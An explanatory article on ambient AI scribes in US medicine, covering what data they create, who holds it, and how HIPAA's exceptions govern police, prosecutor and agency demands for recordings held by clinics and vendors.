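# Ambient clinical AI scribes and government access to medical records

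## What an ambient scribe records and who holds it

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinician's note. The clinician edits the draft and signs it into the patient's electronic health record. Hospitals buy these products mainly to cut the time clinicians spend on paperwork. In the United States, the main federal law on the resulting data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information in any form, including audio.

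Police, prosecutors and government agencies sought medical records from clinics long before ambient scribes existed. Scribes add a near-verbatim account of the visit, which few clinics kept before, and usually store it on an outside company's computers. Investigators can therefore request more information, and can seek records from the company as well as the clinic.

Scribes are now common in large hospital systems. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study by Emory University researchers, covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest electronic records system. It classified 1,744 of them (62.6%) as adopters in June 2025. This is a broad count, because it includes hospitals whose parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80% of the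 installations. In 2026 the research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 health systems, and 68% of the systems used AI for clinical note-taking, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

Surveys of individual physicians give lower figures. Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 20% of the members it surveyed in spring 2025 used voice-based documentation tools such as ambient scribes. The share was 29% in the round that ended in January 2026, though the respondents were not a random sample. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, a category wider than scribes. Much of the gap probably comes from doctors outside large systems and from licensed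 tools that some doctors never open. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a November survey in which more than half of physicians used AI daily, but that figure covers all uses, including literature searches. None of these surveys measured the share of visits that clinicians record.

### From microphone to signed note

In a visit for back pain, for example, a family doctor asks the patient for permission to record, opens an app on a phone, taps a button and puts the phone down. The pilot in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* used Haiku, Epic's mobile app, with DAX Copilot, a scribe from the Microsoft subsidiary Nuance. The university health system in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* similarly ran Abridge through Epic's app. It kept a few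 shared iPads for clinics where personal devices were unavailable, so some visits were evidently recorded on doctors' own phones.

The phone sends the audio to servers that the vendor (the company that supplies the scribe) owns or rents from a cloud host. Speech-recognition software produces a transcript and labels each passage by speaker. A large language model then condenses the transcript into a draft in the usual format of a clinical note. The vendor may run its own model or send the text to another company's, in which case that company also receives the patient's words. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, write that the first versions typically sent the recording, transcript and note to an outside company for human review. Newer versions skip this step. Clinicians in the DAX Copilot pilot usually had their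 draft in less than a minute.

The doctor corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the health record. HIPAA's Security Rule requires clinics and vendors to log activity in systems that hold electronic PHI, so the logs normally show who opened which patient's file and when. An investigator can learn from these logs that a recording existed even after the vendor has deleted the audio.

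Some vendors also keep a de-identified copy to improve the product. HIPAA stops applying to data once a company has removed a fixed list of identifiers, or once a qualified expert has determined that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Speech is hard to de-identify because the list includes voice prints and a patient may say a name or a street aloud. Gerke and Simon write that a vendor can alter the voice, which takes more sophisticated software, or destroy the audio and keep only a transcript with the identifiers removed, which nobody can then check against the recording. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that vendors often fail to follow either of HIPAA's methods strictly. A file that falls short is still PHI, even if the vendor calls it de-identified.

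| Item | What it contains | Who may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound on the phone or tablet | The live conversation, sometimes as a temporary file | Clinic, or the clinician personally |
| Audio recording | Every audible word, in each speaker's voice | Vendor, cloud host; the clinic if the product allows it |
| Transcript | The words as text, with speaker labels | Vendor, cloud host, language-model provider; sometimes the clinic |
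| Draft note | The model's condensed version | Vendor, cloud host, language-model provider, clinic |
| Signed note | The clinician's final version | Clinic; the records-system company if it hosts the record |
| Logs | Users, times, patient identifiers, edits | Each company, for its own systems |
| De-identified copy | Text or altered sound without listed identifiers | Vendor and its cloud host |

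One company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft owns Nuance and is also one of the largest cloud hosts. Epic, whose software already stores the signed notes of many hospitals, was piloting its own scribe when KFF Health News reported on the market.

How long each copy lasts depends on the product and the clinic's settings, and clinicians do not always know how long that is. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, began rolling out Abridge in 2024, including to mental health staff. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), several Kaiser providers said that the consent process does not cover where recordings go, how long they stay there or who has access. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland who sits on a union bargaining committee, said that managers answered such questions with "We are compliant. That's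 it." Kaiser has said that it adopted the tool after careful review and testing. Still, a therapist who does not know where recordings go or who has access cannot tell a patient which companies a prosecutor could approach.

### What the recording holds that the note leaves out

A signed note contains only part of what was said during a visit. The software filters, condenses and rearranges the transcript, as *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes, and the clinician then cuts and corrects the draft. Doctors have traditionally left asides and off-the-record remarks out of the permanent chart. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that a transcript or recording captures those remarks anyway, and that someone could request it in a complaint review, a malpractice case or a legal inquiry.

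Suppose the patient with back pain mentions that her brother gave her two of his oxycodone pills, that she hurt herself helping an undocumented roommate move out, and that a former boyfriend shoved her last month. The note might read "back pain after lifting, partial relief from an opioid, safety at home discussed." The recording would include the brother's name, the source of the pills, the roommate's immigration status and the patient's account of the assault in her own voice. It may also include the voices of other people in the room. The law firm Alston & Bird advises clinics to check that spouses and caretakers know about the recording.

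Patients may say less when a scribe is recording. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms, but does not want audio evidence of drug use. Because the doctor relies on the scribe, the patient gives in and consents to the recording, but doesn't ask the question.

Some institutions don't allow scribes to be used for certain subjects. The California institution in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* forbids their use in care related to abortion, contraception, fertility and gender, and staff must stop the recording if one of these comes up. The remark that raised the subject will already have been captured, so a clinic with such a rule also needs a way to erase what has already been recorded.

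The transcript can also contain errors that matter to an investigator. Speaker-labelling software may attribute words to the wrong person, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* gives the example of a clinician's question being recorded as a fact that the patient reported. "Any cocaine use?" could then read as the patient's admission of drug use. The audio would show who said what, which is one reason early deletion does not always favor the patient.

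Clinics have not yet agreed on how to classify the recordings. The law firm Thompson Coburn tells them to decide whether audio and draft transcripts belong to the "designated record set", the records that patients have a right to see and correct. The AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge compared exam-room audio to handwritten notes. The classification determines what patients can demand, but it gives little protection against the government, because a subpoena reaches material the recipient holds whether or not it is part of the official chart.

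### Covered entities, business associates and subcontractors

HIPAA binds only certain holders of health information. Its covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats) and providers that handle billing or similar transactions electronically. The family doctor's clinic is almost certainly a covered entity, but a therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim may not be.

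A business associate is a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf. A scribe vendor does all four, as the technology company Techvera points out. Federal guidance makes an exception only for services that just transmit data and have no more than transient access to it. Some vendors say they merely pass data along, but Techvera rejects that description for a vendor that keeps audio for 14 days. The records-system company is also a business associate if it hosts the clinic's records or can see them while giving support.

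HIPAA requires the clinic and the vendor to sign a business associate agreement (BAA), a contract that sets out what the vendor may do with protected health information (PHI) and obliges it to protect the data and report breaches. A vendor that receives PHI only to de-identify it also needs a BAA. Foley & Lardner has seen scribe contracts with no compliant BAA, and others that let the vendor train models on PHI without a proper legal basis.

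The cloud host and the language-model provider are subcontractors that handle PHI for the vendor, and they are also business associates under HIPAA. The vendor must sign a BAA with each of them, but the clinic need not, so a clinic can comply fully without knowing every company that has handled data from a visit.

A consumer transcription app breaks this chain. Aaron Maguregui, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, told Wicklund (2025) that a scribe is "a third party listening into the conversation", and doctors can download one to a smartphone in minutes. If a doctor records patients with an app whose maker has signed no BAA, the clinic has disclosed PHI in breach of HIPAA. The maker may still be a business associate, because that status depends on the work it does, not on a signature. In practice, it may not know that the files are medical, and its ordinary terms of service then determine whether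 it keeps the audio, trains on it or gives it to police who ask. If a patient records the visit with a personal app, HIPAA does not apply to the maker's copy because the maker is not working for the clinic. State privacy statutes and the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deceptive promises may still limit what the company does with the recording.

### Requests, subpoenas, orders and warrants

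HIPAA mostly permits disclosure rather than requiring it. Its law-enforcement exceptions list the circumstances in which a covered entity may give PHI to police without the patient's authorization, and a clinic that declines to use them does not violate HIPAA. The Privacy Rule requires disclosure mainly to patients who ask for their own records and to the federal health department when it checks compliance. In a criminal investigation, the obligation to disclose comes from a subpoena, order or warrant, and a court can punish a refusal. Some state laws also require reports that nobody has requested, such as reports of gunshot wounds.

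An informal request involves no judge, and the recipient may legally refuse it. For example, a detective might phone the clinic or email the vendor and ask for the recording. A clinic or business associate must refuse unless one of HIPAA's exceptions applies.

An administrative subpoena is a written demand that an agency issues without a judge's prior approval. The Justice Department can issue one under 18 U.S.C. 3486 when it investigates federal health care offenses. The recipient can ask a court to narrow the subpoena or set it aside. If the recipient does not comply, the agency has to ask a judge to enforce it. The judge generally applies a much lower standard than probable cause, asking whether the agency has the authority to investigate and whether the records are reasonably relevant.

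Prosecutors usually draft a grand jury subpoena in the name of the citizens who decide whether to bring charges. Normally no judge reviews it before it goes out, but it still carries a court's authority from the start, so a recipient who ignores it risks contempt. A recipient who objects can ask the judge to quash it as unreasonable or oppressive.

A judge signs a court order before the recipient sees it. The statute determines what the government must show. To get some records held by online service providers, for example, prosecutors need specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. A judge can also issue a nondisclosure order, which forbids the recipient to tell the patient or anyone else about the demand.

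A search warrant has the strictest requirements. A judge must find probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in the place or account that officers want to search, and the warrant must describe what they may take. The person or organization holding the evidence need not be a suspect. Officers can carry out the search at once, so a clinic ordinarily cannot object until they have the records. When police serve a warrant on a technology company, its staff usually collect the files and send them to the police.

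## How HIPAA treats a government demand sent to the vendor

When a clinic receives a government demand for a recorded visit, 45 CFR 164.512, part of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, lists when it may disclose PHI without the patient's authorization. Under 45 CFR 164.502(a)(3), a vendor may disclose PHI only as its BAA permits or as required by law. A clinic therefore has some freedom to help a detective who has no subpoena, while a vendor usually has none. Once investigators hold a valid subpoena or a warrant, the clinic and the vendor are in nearly the same position.

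### The law-enforcement exceptions

Section 164.512(f) contains six permissions to disclose PHI to a law enforcement official. HIPAA defines that official as an employee of any federal, state, local or tribal agency who has legal power to investigate a possible violation of law or to bring a criminal, civil or administrative case over one. The definition covers immigration officers as well as homicide detectives.

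Paragraph (f)(1) deals with legal compulsion. A clinic may make reports that a statute requires, such as reports of certain wounds. It may comply with a court order, a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a subpoena from a judicial officer. It may also answer an administrative request, a category that includes administrative subpoenas and civil investigative demands, if the request meets three conditions:

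1. The information has to be relevant and material to a lawful investigation.
2. The agency has to say specifically what it wants and ask for no more than its purpose reasonably calls for.
3. De-identified information could not reasonably be used instead.

For recorded visits, the limit on scope probably matters most. An agency can easily defend a subpoena for one patient's visit on one date, but a subpoena for every recording a vendor holds from a clinic needs a purpose broad enough to justify it. The condition on de-identified information could matter in a billing investigation, since an agency that wants to know how long visits lasted may not need names. However, the clinic need not investigate the agency's reasoning. Under 164.514(h), it may rely on the agency's own subpoena or separate written statement if the document meets the conditions on its face and the reliance is reasonable.

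Paragraph (f)(2) covers the informal request. When an officer is trying to identify or locate a suspect, fugitive, material witness or missing person, the clinic may disclose only these facts:

- name and address
- date and place of birth
- Social Security number
- blood type and Rh factor
- type of injury
- date and time of treatment
- date and time of death
- distinguishing physical characteristics, such as height, weight, hair color, scars and tattoos

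The clinic may not add DNA data, dental records or any analysis of body fluids or tissue, including drug tests. Recordings are not on the list either, so an officer could learn the date and time of a patient's visit but not what the patient said.

Under (f)(3), a clinic may answer an officer's request about a suspected crime victim if the victim agrees. If incapacity or another emergency prevents the victim from agreeing, the officer must state that the information is needed to find out whether someone else broke the law, that it will not be used against the victim, and that the police work cannot wait. The clinic must also judge that disclosure is in the victim's best interests.

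The other three permissions let a clinic go to the police on its own initiative. Under (f)(4), it may report a death that it suspects resulted from a crime. Under (f)(5), it may hand over what it believes in good faith is evidence of a crime on its premises. Under (f)(6), a provider giving emergency care elsewhere may report a crime, its location and the perpetrator. These paragraphs let a clinic give police the scribe's audio of a patient assaulting a nurse, but not report a patient who merely mentions buying pills from a friend.

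The official online text of these provisions is out of date. In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) amended 164.512 as part of a rule on reproductive health records. One amendment limited the permission for administrative requests to those "for which response is required by law". On June 18, 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated most of the rule, leaving in force only some changes to the privacy notices that clinics give patients. The government's online edition, eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures*, still printed the added phrase in August 2026. The Kansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Opinion No. 2025-17* (2025), issued eight weeks after the ruling, also quotes the phrase as current law.

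Without that phrase, a clinic could argue that it may answer an agency letter that no court would enforce, if the letter counts as "similar process authorized under law" and meets the three conditions. The change does not help the vendor, because 164.502(a)(3) separately limits its disclosures to those the law requires or the BAA allows.

### Oversight, court proceedings, threats and national security

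Several other paragraphs of 164.512 let government bodies obtain PHI. Paragraph (a) permits any disclosure required by law. The eCFR's *Security and Privacy* defines "required by law" to cover any legal mandate that compels disclosure and that a court can enforce. Its examples include court orders, warrants, grand jury subpoenas, civil investigative demands, and subpoenas from inspectors general or administrative bodies with power to demand information.

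HHS wrote in its explanation of the 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024) that paragraph (a) does not cover disclosures beyond what the law requires, and that clinics may not use it to volunteer information. The court vacated that rule, but these remarks describe older provisions that remain in force. Under paragraph (a)(2), a disclosure required by law must still meet any conditions in paragraphs (c), (e) and (f). An administrative subpoena from investigators therefore has to pass the three-part test even though it is a legal mandate.

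Paragraph (d), on health oversight, is wider. A clinic may disclose PHI to an oversight agency for audits, inspections, licensing cases and civil or criminal investigations of the health care system or of public benefit programs. The agency needs legal authority for the activity, but paragraph (d) does not require a subpoena, so a state medical board examining a doctor's opioid prescribing could simply ask for recordings of visits. The main limit is that when a patient is under investigation, paragraph (d) applies only if the investigation arises from and directly relates to the patient's health care or a claim for health-related public benefits. Police who suspect a patient of buying pills from a coworker could not rely on it.

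Paragraph (e) governs court and administrative proceedings. A clinic may disclose only the PHI that a court or tribunal order expressly authorizes. For a subpoena without such an order, the clinic needs what the rule calls satisfactory assurances. HHS's *What “satisfactory assurances” must a covered entity* describes two forms. The party seeking the records can document that it tried in good faith to notify the patient in writing, that the time for objections has passed and that no objection remains unresolved. Alternatively, it can show that it has asked for a protective order, which limits use of the records to the case and requires their return or destruction afterward. The clinic may also notify the patient or seek a protective order itself. According to HHS, paragraph (e) does not permit disclosures to law enforcement that paragraph (f) restricts.

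Under paragraph (j), a clinic may disclose PHI if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat, and if the recipient can reasonably do something about it. It may also disclose PHI to help police identify or arrest a person who has admitted taking part in a violent crime that probably caused serious physical harm. In that case, it may release only the admission and the short list of facts in (f)(2). If the visit was recorded, the clinic may release a clip but not the whole file. This permission does not apply if the clinic heard the admission in therapy or in treatment for the tendency to commit such crimes.

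Paragraph (k) covers special government functions. A clinic may give PHI to federal officials for lawful intelligence and national security work without a subpoena or the three-part test. It may give a jail, or an officer who has lawful custody of a patient, the information needed for the patient's care, for safety or for order in the facility. Government benefit programs may share eligibility and enrollment data with one another when a statute or regulation requires or expressly authorizes it.

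### Why the vendor has less discretion

HHS's *Business Associates* explains that the Privacy Rule originally applied by law only to covered entities, and HHS bound their vendors through contracts. Later changes made vendors directly liable for misusing PHI, but section 164.512 still grants its permissions to covered entities.

A vendor may therefore rely on one of those exceptions only if its BAA permits the disclosure or the law requires it. Under 164.504(e), a BAA may let the vendor do much of what the clinic could do itself, but nothing the clinic could not. A BAA that lets the vendor disclose PHI "as permitted by 45 CFR 164.512" would arguably give it the clinic's discretion to answer a detective, while one with only HIPAA's mandatory terms would not. A legal mandate is enough even if the BAA never mentions subpoenas.

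Most vendors therefore cannot use the optional exceptions. An employee who reviews transcripts for quality and comes across a threat to kill someone cannot call the police under paragraph (j) unless the BAA allows it, but can tell the clinic, which can then decide whether to call. Without that permission, a vendor also may not give recordings to a federal agent who requests them on national security grounds but has no compulsory process. The exception for crimes on the premises refers to the covered entity's premises, so a vendor cannot apply it to its own offices or servers.

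HIPAA makes some allowance for whistleblowers. Under 164.502(j)(1), a clinic does not violate the Privacy Rule when a business associate discloses PHI to a health oversight agency, or to the business associate's own lawyer, in the good-faith belief that the clinic acted unlawfully or endangered patients. A vendor that discovered invented visits in a clinic's billing could rely on this provision. It expressly protects the clinic but is less clear about the vendor, and it does not cover disclosures to police in general.

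It is less clear whether the three-part test binds a vendor that receives an administrative subpoena. The safer reading is that it does, because 164.502(a)(3) forbids a vendor to disclose PHI in a way that would violate the Privacy Rule if the clinic did it, and a clinic that answered a subpoena failing the test would violate the rule. A vendor might instead conclude that an enforceable subpoena is enough, since the same provision allows disclosures required by law. Given the safer reading, the vendor has good reason to ask the agency for a written statement that the test's conditions are met.

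A vendor that refuses an improper request may worry about the federal ban on information blocking, which penalizes certain companies and providers for unreasonably withholding electronic health information. In its client brief *Federal Judge Vacates HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Privacy Rule* (2025), the law firm Coppersmith Brockelman advises that refusing a request is not information blocking when the request fails a HIPAA condition for the disclosure. This advice covers refusing an agency's demand that fails the three-part test.

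### One recorded visit, six demands

Suppose a warehouse worker with a bad knee tells his family doctor that he buys oxycodone from a coworker and has no immigration papers. An AI scribe records the visit. The doctor's signed note mentions opioid use without a prescription but omits the patient's immigration status. The vendor keeps the audio and transcript for 30 days.

A detective investigating the coworker calls and asks what the patient said. The clinic must not tell him. If he is trying to locate the patient as a suspect or material witness, the clinic may, but need not, give him the facts listed in (f)(2) after verifying his identity. The vendor must withhold even those facts unless its BAA permits such disclosures, and should refer the detective to the clinic.

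**An agency subpoena in a proceeding.** The patient complains to a state labor agency that his employer fired him over the injury, and the agency's lawyer subpoenas the record of the visit for a hearing. Paragraph (e) applies, so the clinic or vendor needs proof of notice to the patient or of a request for a protective order, unless the tribunal has ordered the disclosure. Notice gives the patient a chance to argue that only the discussion of his knee is needed for the hearing.

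If the Justice Department suspects the clinic of billing Medicaid for five-minute visits as long ones, it can subpoena a month of recordings under section 3486, a power Congress created in HIPAA in 1996. The subpoena counts as "required by law" under HIPAA's definition and must meet the three-part test. Prosecutors would then have a patient's words even though nobody suspects him of fraud. Section 3486 lets them use his health information in a case against him only if the case arises from his receipt of or payment for health care or from a fraudulent health claim, or if a court authorizes it for good cause. That limit is more useful to him than anything in HIPAA's privacy rules. The department has also used administrative subpoenas to seek the records of transgender young people, as Lambda Legal's *3 Things to Know About Privacy and Your Medical Records* (2026) recounts.

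If a federal grand jury investigating the coworker's drug sales subpoenas the recording, HIPAA permits disclosure without the three-part test, notice to the patient or a protective order. The clinic or vendor must comply unless a judge narrows or quashes the subpoena. The Kansas Attorney General's 2025 opinion cites a 2002 federal ruling that such a subpoena overrides patients' privacy interest in their medical records. That is too broad as a general rule, because judges can still intervene on constitutional or other grounds. Law360's *DOJ Has 'Negligible Interest' In Trans Patient Info, Judge Says* reports that, in the dispute over gender-care records, a California judge found that grand jury demands for patients' identities likely violated the Fifth Amendment. Associated Press' *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care* (2026) reports a similar intervention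 in New York.

A judge issues a **search warrant** after finding probable cause to believe that the recording contains evidence of the coworker's sales. HIPAA permits disclosure within the warrant's terms, and neither the clinic nor the vendor may refuse. If officers serve the vendor, the clinic may have no part in the process.

Immigration officers can sign their own administrative warrants for a person's arrest or removal, without a judge. Such a warrant directs officers to take the person into custody but does not order a clinic to produce records, so a disclosure in response is not required by law. The officer may still ask for the facts listed in (f)(2), which include the patient's address and place of birth. The clinic may provide them only if the man counts as a suspect or fugitive. HIPAA defines neither word, so it is open to argument whether someone wanted only for civil removal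 qualifies. The clinic can avoid the argument by declining the request. In any case, (f)(2) does not cover his remark about lacking papers.

The answer changes if the officer brings an immigration subpoena for the recording. A federal court can enforce the subpoena, so the three-part test applies and the clinic or vendor must comply or object.

| Demand | Clinic | Vendor | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
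| Detective's call | May give the listed facts to help identify or locate a suspect, fugitive, witness or missing person; need not | Must refuse unless the BAA allows it | The company or clinic that took the call; the patient on request |
| Agency subpoena in a proceeding | May comply after notice or a protective order request; must if the subpoena is enforceable, unless it objects successfully | Same | The patient, if the agency chose notice; otherwise perhaps only the parties |
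| Section 3486 subpoena | May comply if the three-part test is met; must unless a court sets the subpoena aside | Same | The recipient; the patient on request, possibly after a delay |
| Grand jury subpoena | May comply without the three-part test; must unless a court quashes it | Same | The recipient; the patient on request, possibly after a delay |
| Search warrant | Must allow the search or produce the files | Same | The recipient; the clinic may not know if officers serve the vendor |
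| Immigration officer's administrative warrant | Need not disclose; may at most give the listed facts, if the patient counts as a suspect or fugitive | Must refuse unless the BAA allows it | The company or clinic that the officer asked; the patient on request |

In 2025, a Kansas district attorney told the state's attorney general that providers were refusing valid subpoenas and court orders because the Privacy Rule says only that they "may disclose". The attorney general replied that such refusals violate Kansas law and risk contempt, even though HIPAA allows them. The opinion also concludes that a provider cannot make prosecutors sign a promise to follow HIPAA before it complies, or rely on another state's stricter privacy law where that law does not apply. The opinion does not bind courts and comes from an office with an interest in obtaining records, but its central point, that a refusal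 HIPAA allows can still violate state law, follows from the structure of the rule.

Even so, the right to object remains. The opinion cites *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004) for the view that HIPAA's rules are procedural. In that case, though, the federal appeals court upheld an order quashing the government's subpoena for abortion records because the burden of disclosure outweighed the records' value as evidence.

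Investigators can sometimes get what the vendor holds by subpoenaing the clinic, because a subpoena normally covers material in the recipient's possession, custody or control. If the clinic can download the worker's audio from the vendor's website, or has a contractual right to demand it, the subpoena may require the clinic to retrieve the file.

### How much they disclose and who finds out

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires clinics and vendors to make reasonable efforts to limit a disclosure to the information needed for its purpose. A clinic may not send an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. The rule applies to optional disclosures, including responses to oversight agencies and detectives. But when a public official states that a request is for the minimum necessary, the clinic may rely on that statement if doing so is reasonable.

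The minimum-necessary rule does not apply to disclosures required by law, where the subpoena, order or warrant sets the limit. If a grand jury asks for "the note of the March 3 visit", a vendor that also sends the audio has disclosed more than the law required, and HIPAA does not excuse the excess. A request for "all records of the visit" probably covers the audio and transcript. A clinic that thinks this too broad can negotiate with the prosecutor or go to court, but it cannot simply withhold the recording on minimum-necessary grounds.

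The patient usually learns about a disclosure only by asking. Section 164.528 gives patients a right to an accounting of disclosures made in the previous six years. For each disclosure, the clinic must give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information, and the purpose or a copy of the written request. The clinic has 60 days to respond, with one possible 30-day extension, and the first accounting in any 12 months is free.

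The accounting omits disclosures for national security and those made to jails and officers about people in custody. An agency can also suspend the patient's right to learn of a disclosure by stating in writing that an accounting would probably impede its work and how long the suspension must last. An oral statement can suspend the right for up to 30 days. A nondisclosure order may also bar the recipient of a demand from revealing it.

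A clinic's accounting of disclosures covers those its vendors make, and every BAA must require the vendor to supply the information for it. But HIPAA does not require the vendor to warn the clinic when a subpoena arrives. The vendor must report disclosures that its contract does not allow, and the contract always allows disclosures that the law requires. Without a stronger term in the BAA, a clinic might not learn that prosecutors had its patient's recording until the patient asked for an accounting months later, when it would be too late to contest the subpoena.

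### Whether a therapy transcript counts as psychotherapy notes

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which raises the question of whether a recorded therapy session qualifies. Psychotherapy notes are those a mental health professional records, in any medium, to document or analyze the conversation in a counseling session, and keeps separate from the rest of the patient's record. The definition excludes session times, prescriptions, test results, and any summary of the diagnosis, treatment plan, symptoms or progress.

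A stored transcript meets part of this definition because it documents the conversation, and the medium does not matter. It is less clear that the professional "records" it when a vendor's software produces the text, although a therapist could argue that the scribe is a tool like a tape recorder. The separation requirement is the bigger obstacle. A transcript that sits beside the progress note in the health record, where other staff can open it, is part of that record. One that only the therapist can open is more likely to qualify. HIPAA's text does not settle the question, so a clinic that treats every transcript as psychotherapy notes is taking a legal risk.

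The label also creates a problem for the scribe. With few exceptions, a clinic needs the patient's written authorization to use or disclose psychotherapy notes. One exception lets the therapist who wrote the notes use them for treatment. Another covers programs that train students and practitioners to do therapy, so it would not cover a vendor training a model. No exception mentions a vendor that stores the notes. A clinic that wants the extra protection should therefore get authorization before the first recording.

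Even then, the protection against government demands is modest. Its exceptions include disclosures required by law, oversight of the therapist who wrote the notes, requests from coroners and medical examiners, and serious and imminent threats. A grand jury subpoena or a warrant therefore still covers the transcript. The label would stop some optional disclosures, such as a voluntary handover to intelligence officials or to an agency investigating someone other than the therapist.

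The psychotherapist-patient privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), offers patients more protection because it can give a judge grounds to block a subpoena for what a patient told a therapist. The privilege comes from the law of evidence. Courts cited in the Kansas opinion have held that HIPAA creates no privilege of its own.

### Records that agencies can get elsewhere

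Agencies can learn a lot about a patient without approaching the clinic or the vendor. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, described several routes in a September 2026 article republished on Techdirt. Every state runs a database that logs who filled which controlled-substance prescription, and federal agents can often search it with a subpoena issued by their own agency. Health information exchanges, which let hospitals swap identifiable records, hold much more clinical detail. HHS has approached state exchanges about using their data for vaccine research, and one proposal would give it data on 90% of Americans' medical records by 2028. Federal payers hold claims with names, addresses, diagnoses and dates of treatment. In 2025 the agency that runs Medicaid shared enrollees' data with immigration authorities, and a group of states sued. None of these sources would normally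 hold the warehouse worker's recording, and his pills would not appear in the prescription database because he had no prescription. But an exchange could hold the signed note, including anything the scribe's draft added about opioids.

### The dispute over discretion

The exceptions that allow disclosure without a patient's authorization have serious purposes. A clinic that bills for visits that never happened will not volunteer the evidence, and its patients may not know about the fraud. If investigators needed each patient's authorization, one patient's refusal could protect a dishonest clinic. Children and dependent adults may be unable to authorize a report about the person who is hurting them. A doctor who hears a credible threat to kill someone may have only hours to act. In a passage reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS explained when it wrote the rule that it did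 not intend to obstruct access to information that governments consider important enough to require by law. Recordings strengthen the case for these exceptions in some respects, because they can show how long a visit lasted, whether the doctor examined the patient, and exactly what an abused patient said.

Critics object that HIPAA leaves too much to the judgment of the agency requesting records and of whoever receives the request. An oversight agency or an intelligence official may not need a judge's approval, and an agency that issues an administrative subpoena can vouch for its own compliance with the three-part test. A clinic under pressure from an officer has little reason to refuse a disclosure that HIPAA allows, and the rule presumes its good faith if it relies on paragraph (j). Patients cannot sue under HIPAA when a clinic or vendor discloses records improperly. Oliva also points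 out that HIPAA's limits no longer apply once the data leave the organizations it covers. Police and prosecutors are not covered entities, so HIPAA does not restrict what they do with a recording they obtain.

The critics' argument is weakest for emergencies, because someone could die before a judge rules. It is stronger for oversight and fraud investigations, which can last months and leave time for a court to review a request. These investigations are also the most likely to collect many recordings from patients nobody suspects of wrongdoing. In the billing case, the month of recordings would include the warehouse worker's remark about his immigration papers.

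## How pharmacy chains and cloud companies answer government demands

HIPAA limits what a clinic or vendor may disclose, but much still depends on who reads a government demand, whether the recipient objects and whether it tells anyone. No scribe vendor appears to publish a count of the demands it receives. Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, confirmed in 2026 that it receives such demands but would not say how many or what share it complies with, according to the *Wearable Device Government Data Transparency Tracker*. The closest comparisons are pharmacy chains, which described their practices to members of Congress in 2023, and cloud companies, some of which publish figures.

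### What eight pharmacy companies told Congress

In June 2023 Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Sara Jacobs asked the seven largest US pharmacy chains and Amazon Pharmacy how they respond when police demand prescription records. The lawmakers reported the answers to HHS in December, in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2023) published. None of the eight companies required a warrant unless a state law did. Several cited the HIPAA exceptions for legal process and administrative requests. Louisiana, Montana and Pennsylvania protect medical data more strictly, but their laws do not bind federal investigators.

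Legal professionals at Amazon, Cigna, Optum Rx, Walmart and Walgreens reviewed each demand before their company answered. CVS Health, Kroger and Rite Aid told pharmacy staff to process demands in the store, and said that staff were under extreme pressure to respond immediately. CVS and Kroger defended the practice by saying that they train their staff, who can also call the legal department.

Of the eight companies, only Amazon had a policy of telling customers about police demands when the law allows it. To find out about a demand, customers of the other seven would normally have had to ask for an accounting of disclosures, which hardly anyone does. CVS, the largest pharmacy by prescription revenue, received fewer than ten requests for an accounting in a year.

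The eight companies together received tens of thousands of legal demands a year, most of them from parties to civil lawsuits. The lawmakers estimated that police obtain the prescription records of thousands of Americans each year without a warrant. That estimate is rough because some of the companies did not record whether a demand came from police or a private litigant.

During the inquiry, Walgreens and Kroger joined CVS in promising to publish annual figures on police demands. Publishing these figures does not raise the standard for handing records over. The lawmakers also urged HHS to require a warrant, but HHS did not do so in its 2024 rule, which a court has since largely vacated. The federal standard that the pharmacies cited is therefore the same as it was in 2023. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

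Most scribe vendors, unlike pharmacies, cannot use HIPAA's optional exceptions, so they should disclose less when police have no legal process. But a vendor could easily repeat the pharmacies' mistakes in handling subpoenas. A small scribe company may have no lawyer on staff, and a subpoena may first reach a customer-support employee who doesn't know the three-part test. The vendor may also have no way to contact the patient, so any warning would have to go through the clinic.

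The lawmakers cited email providers as a better model. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of a person's emails from a provider. The ruling was binding in only four states, but Google, Yahoo and Microsoft began to insist on warrants nationwide. The lawmakers argued that pharmacies could do the same and let any agency that objected go to court.

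### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers a scribe vendor

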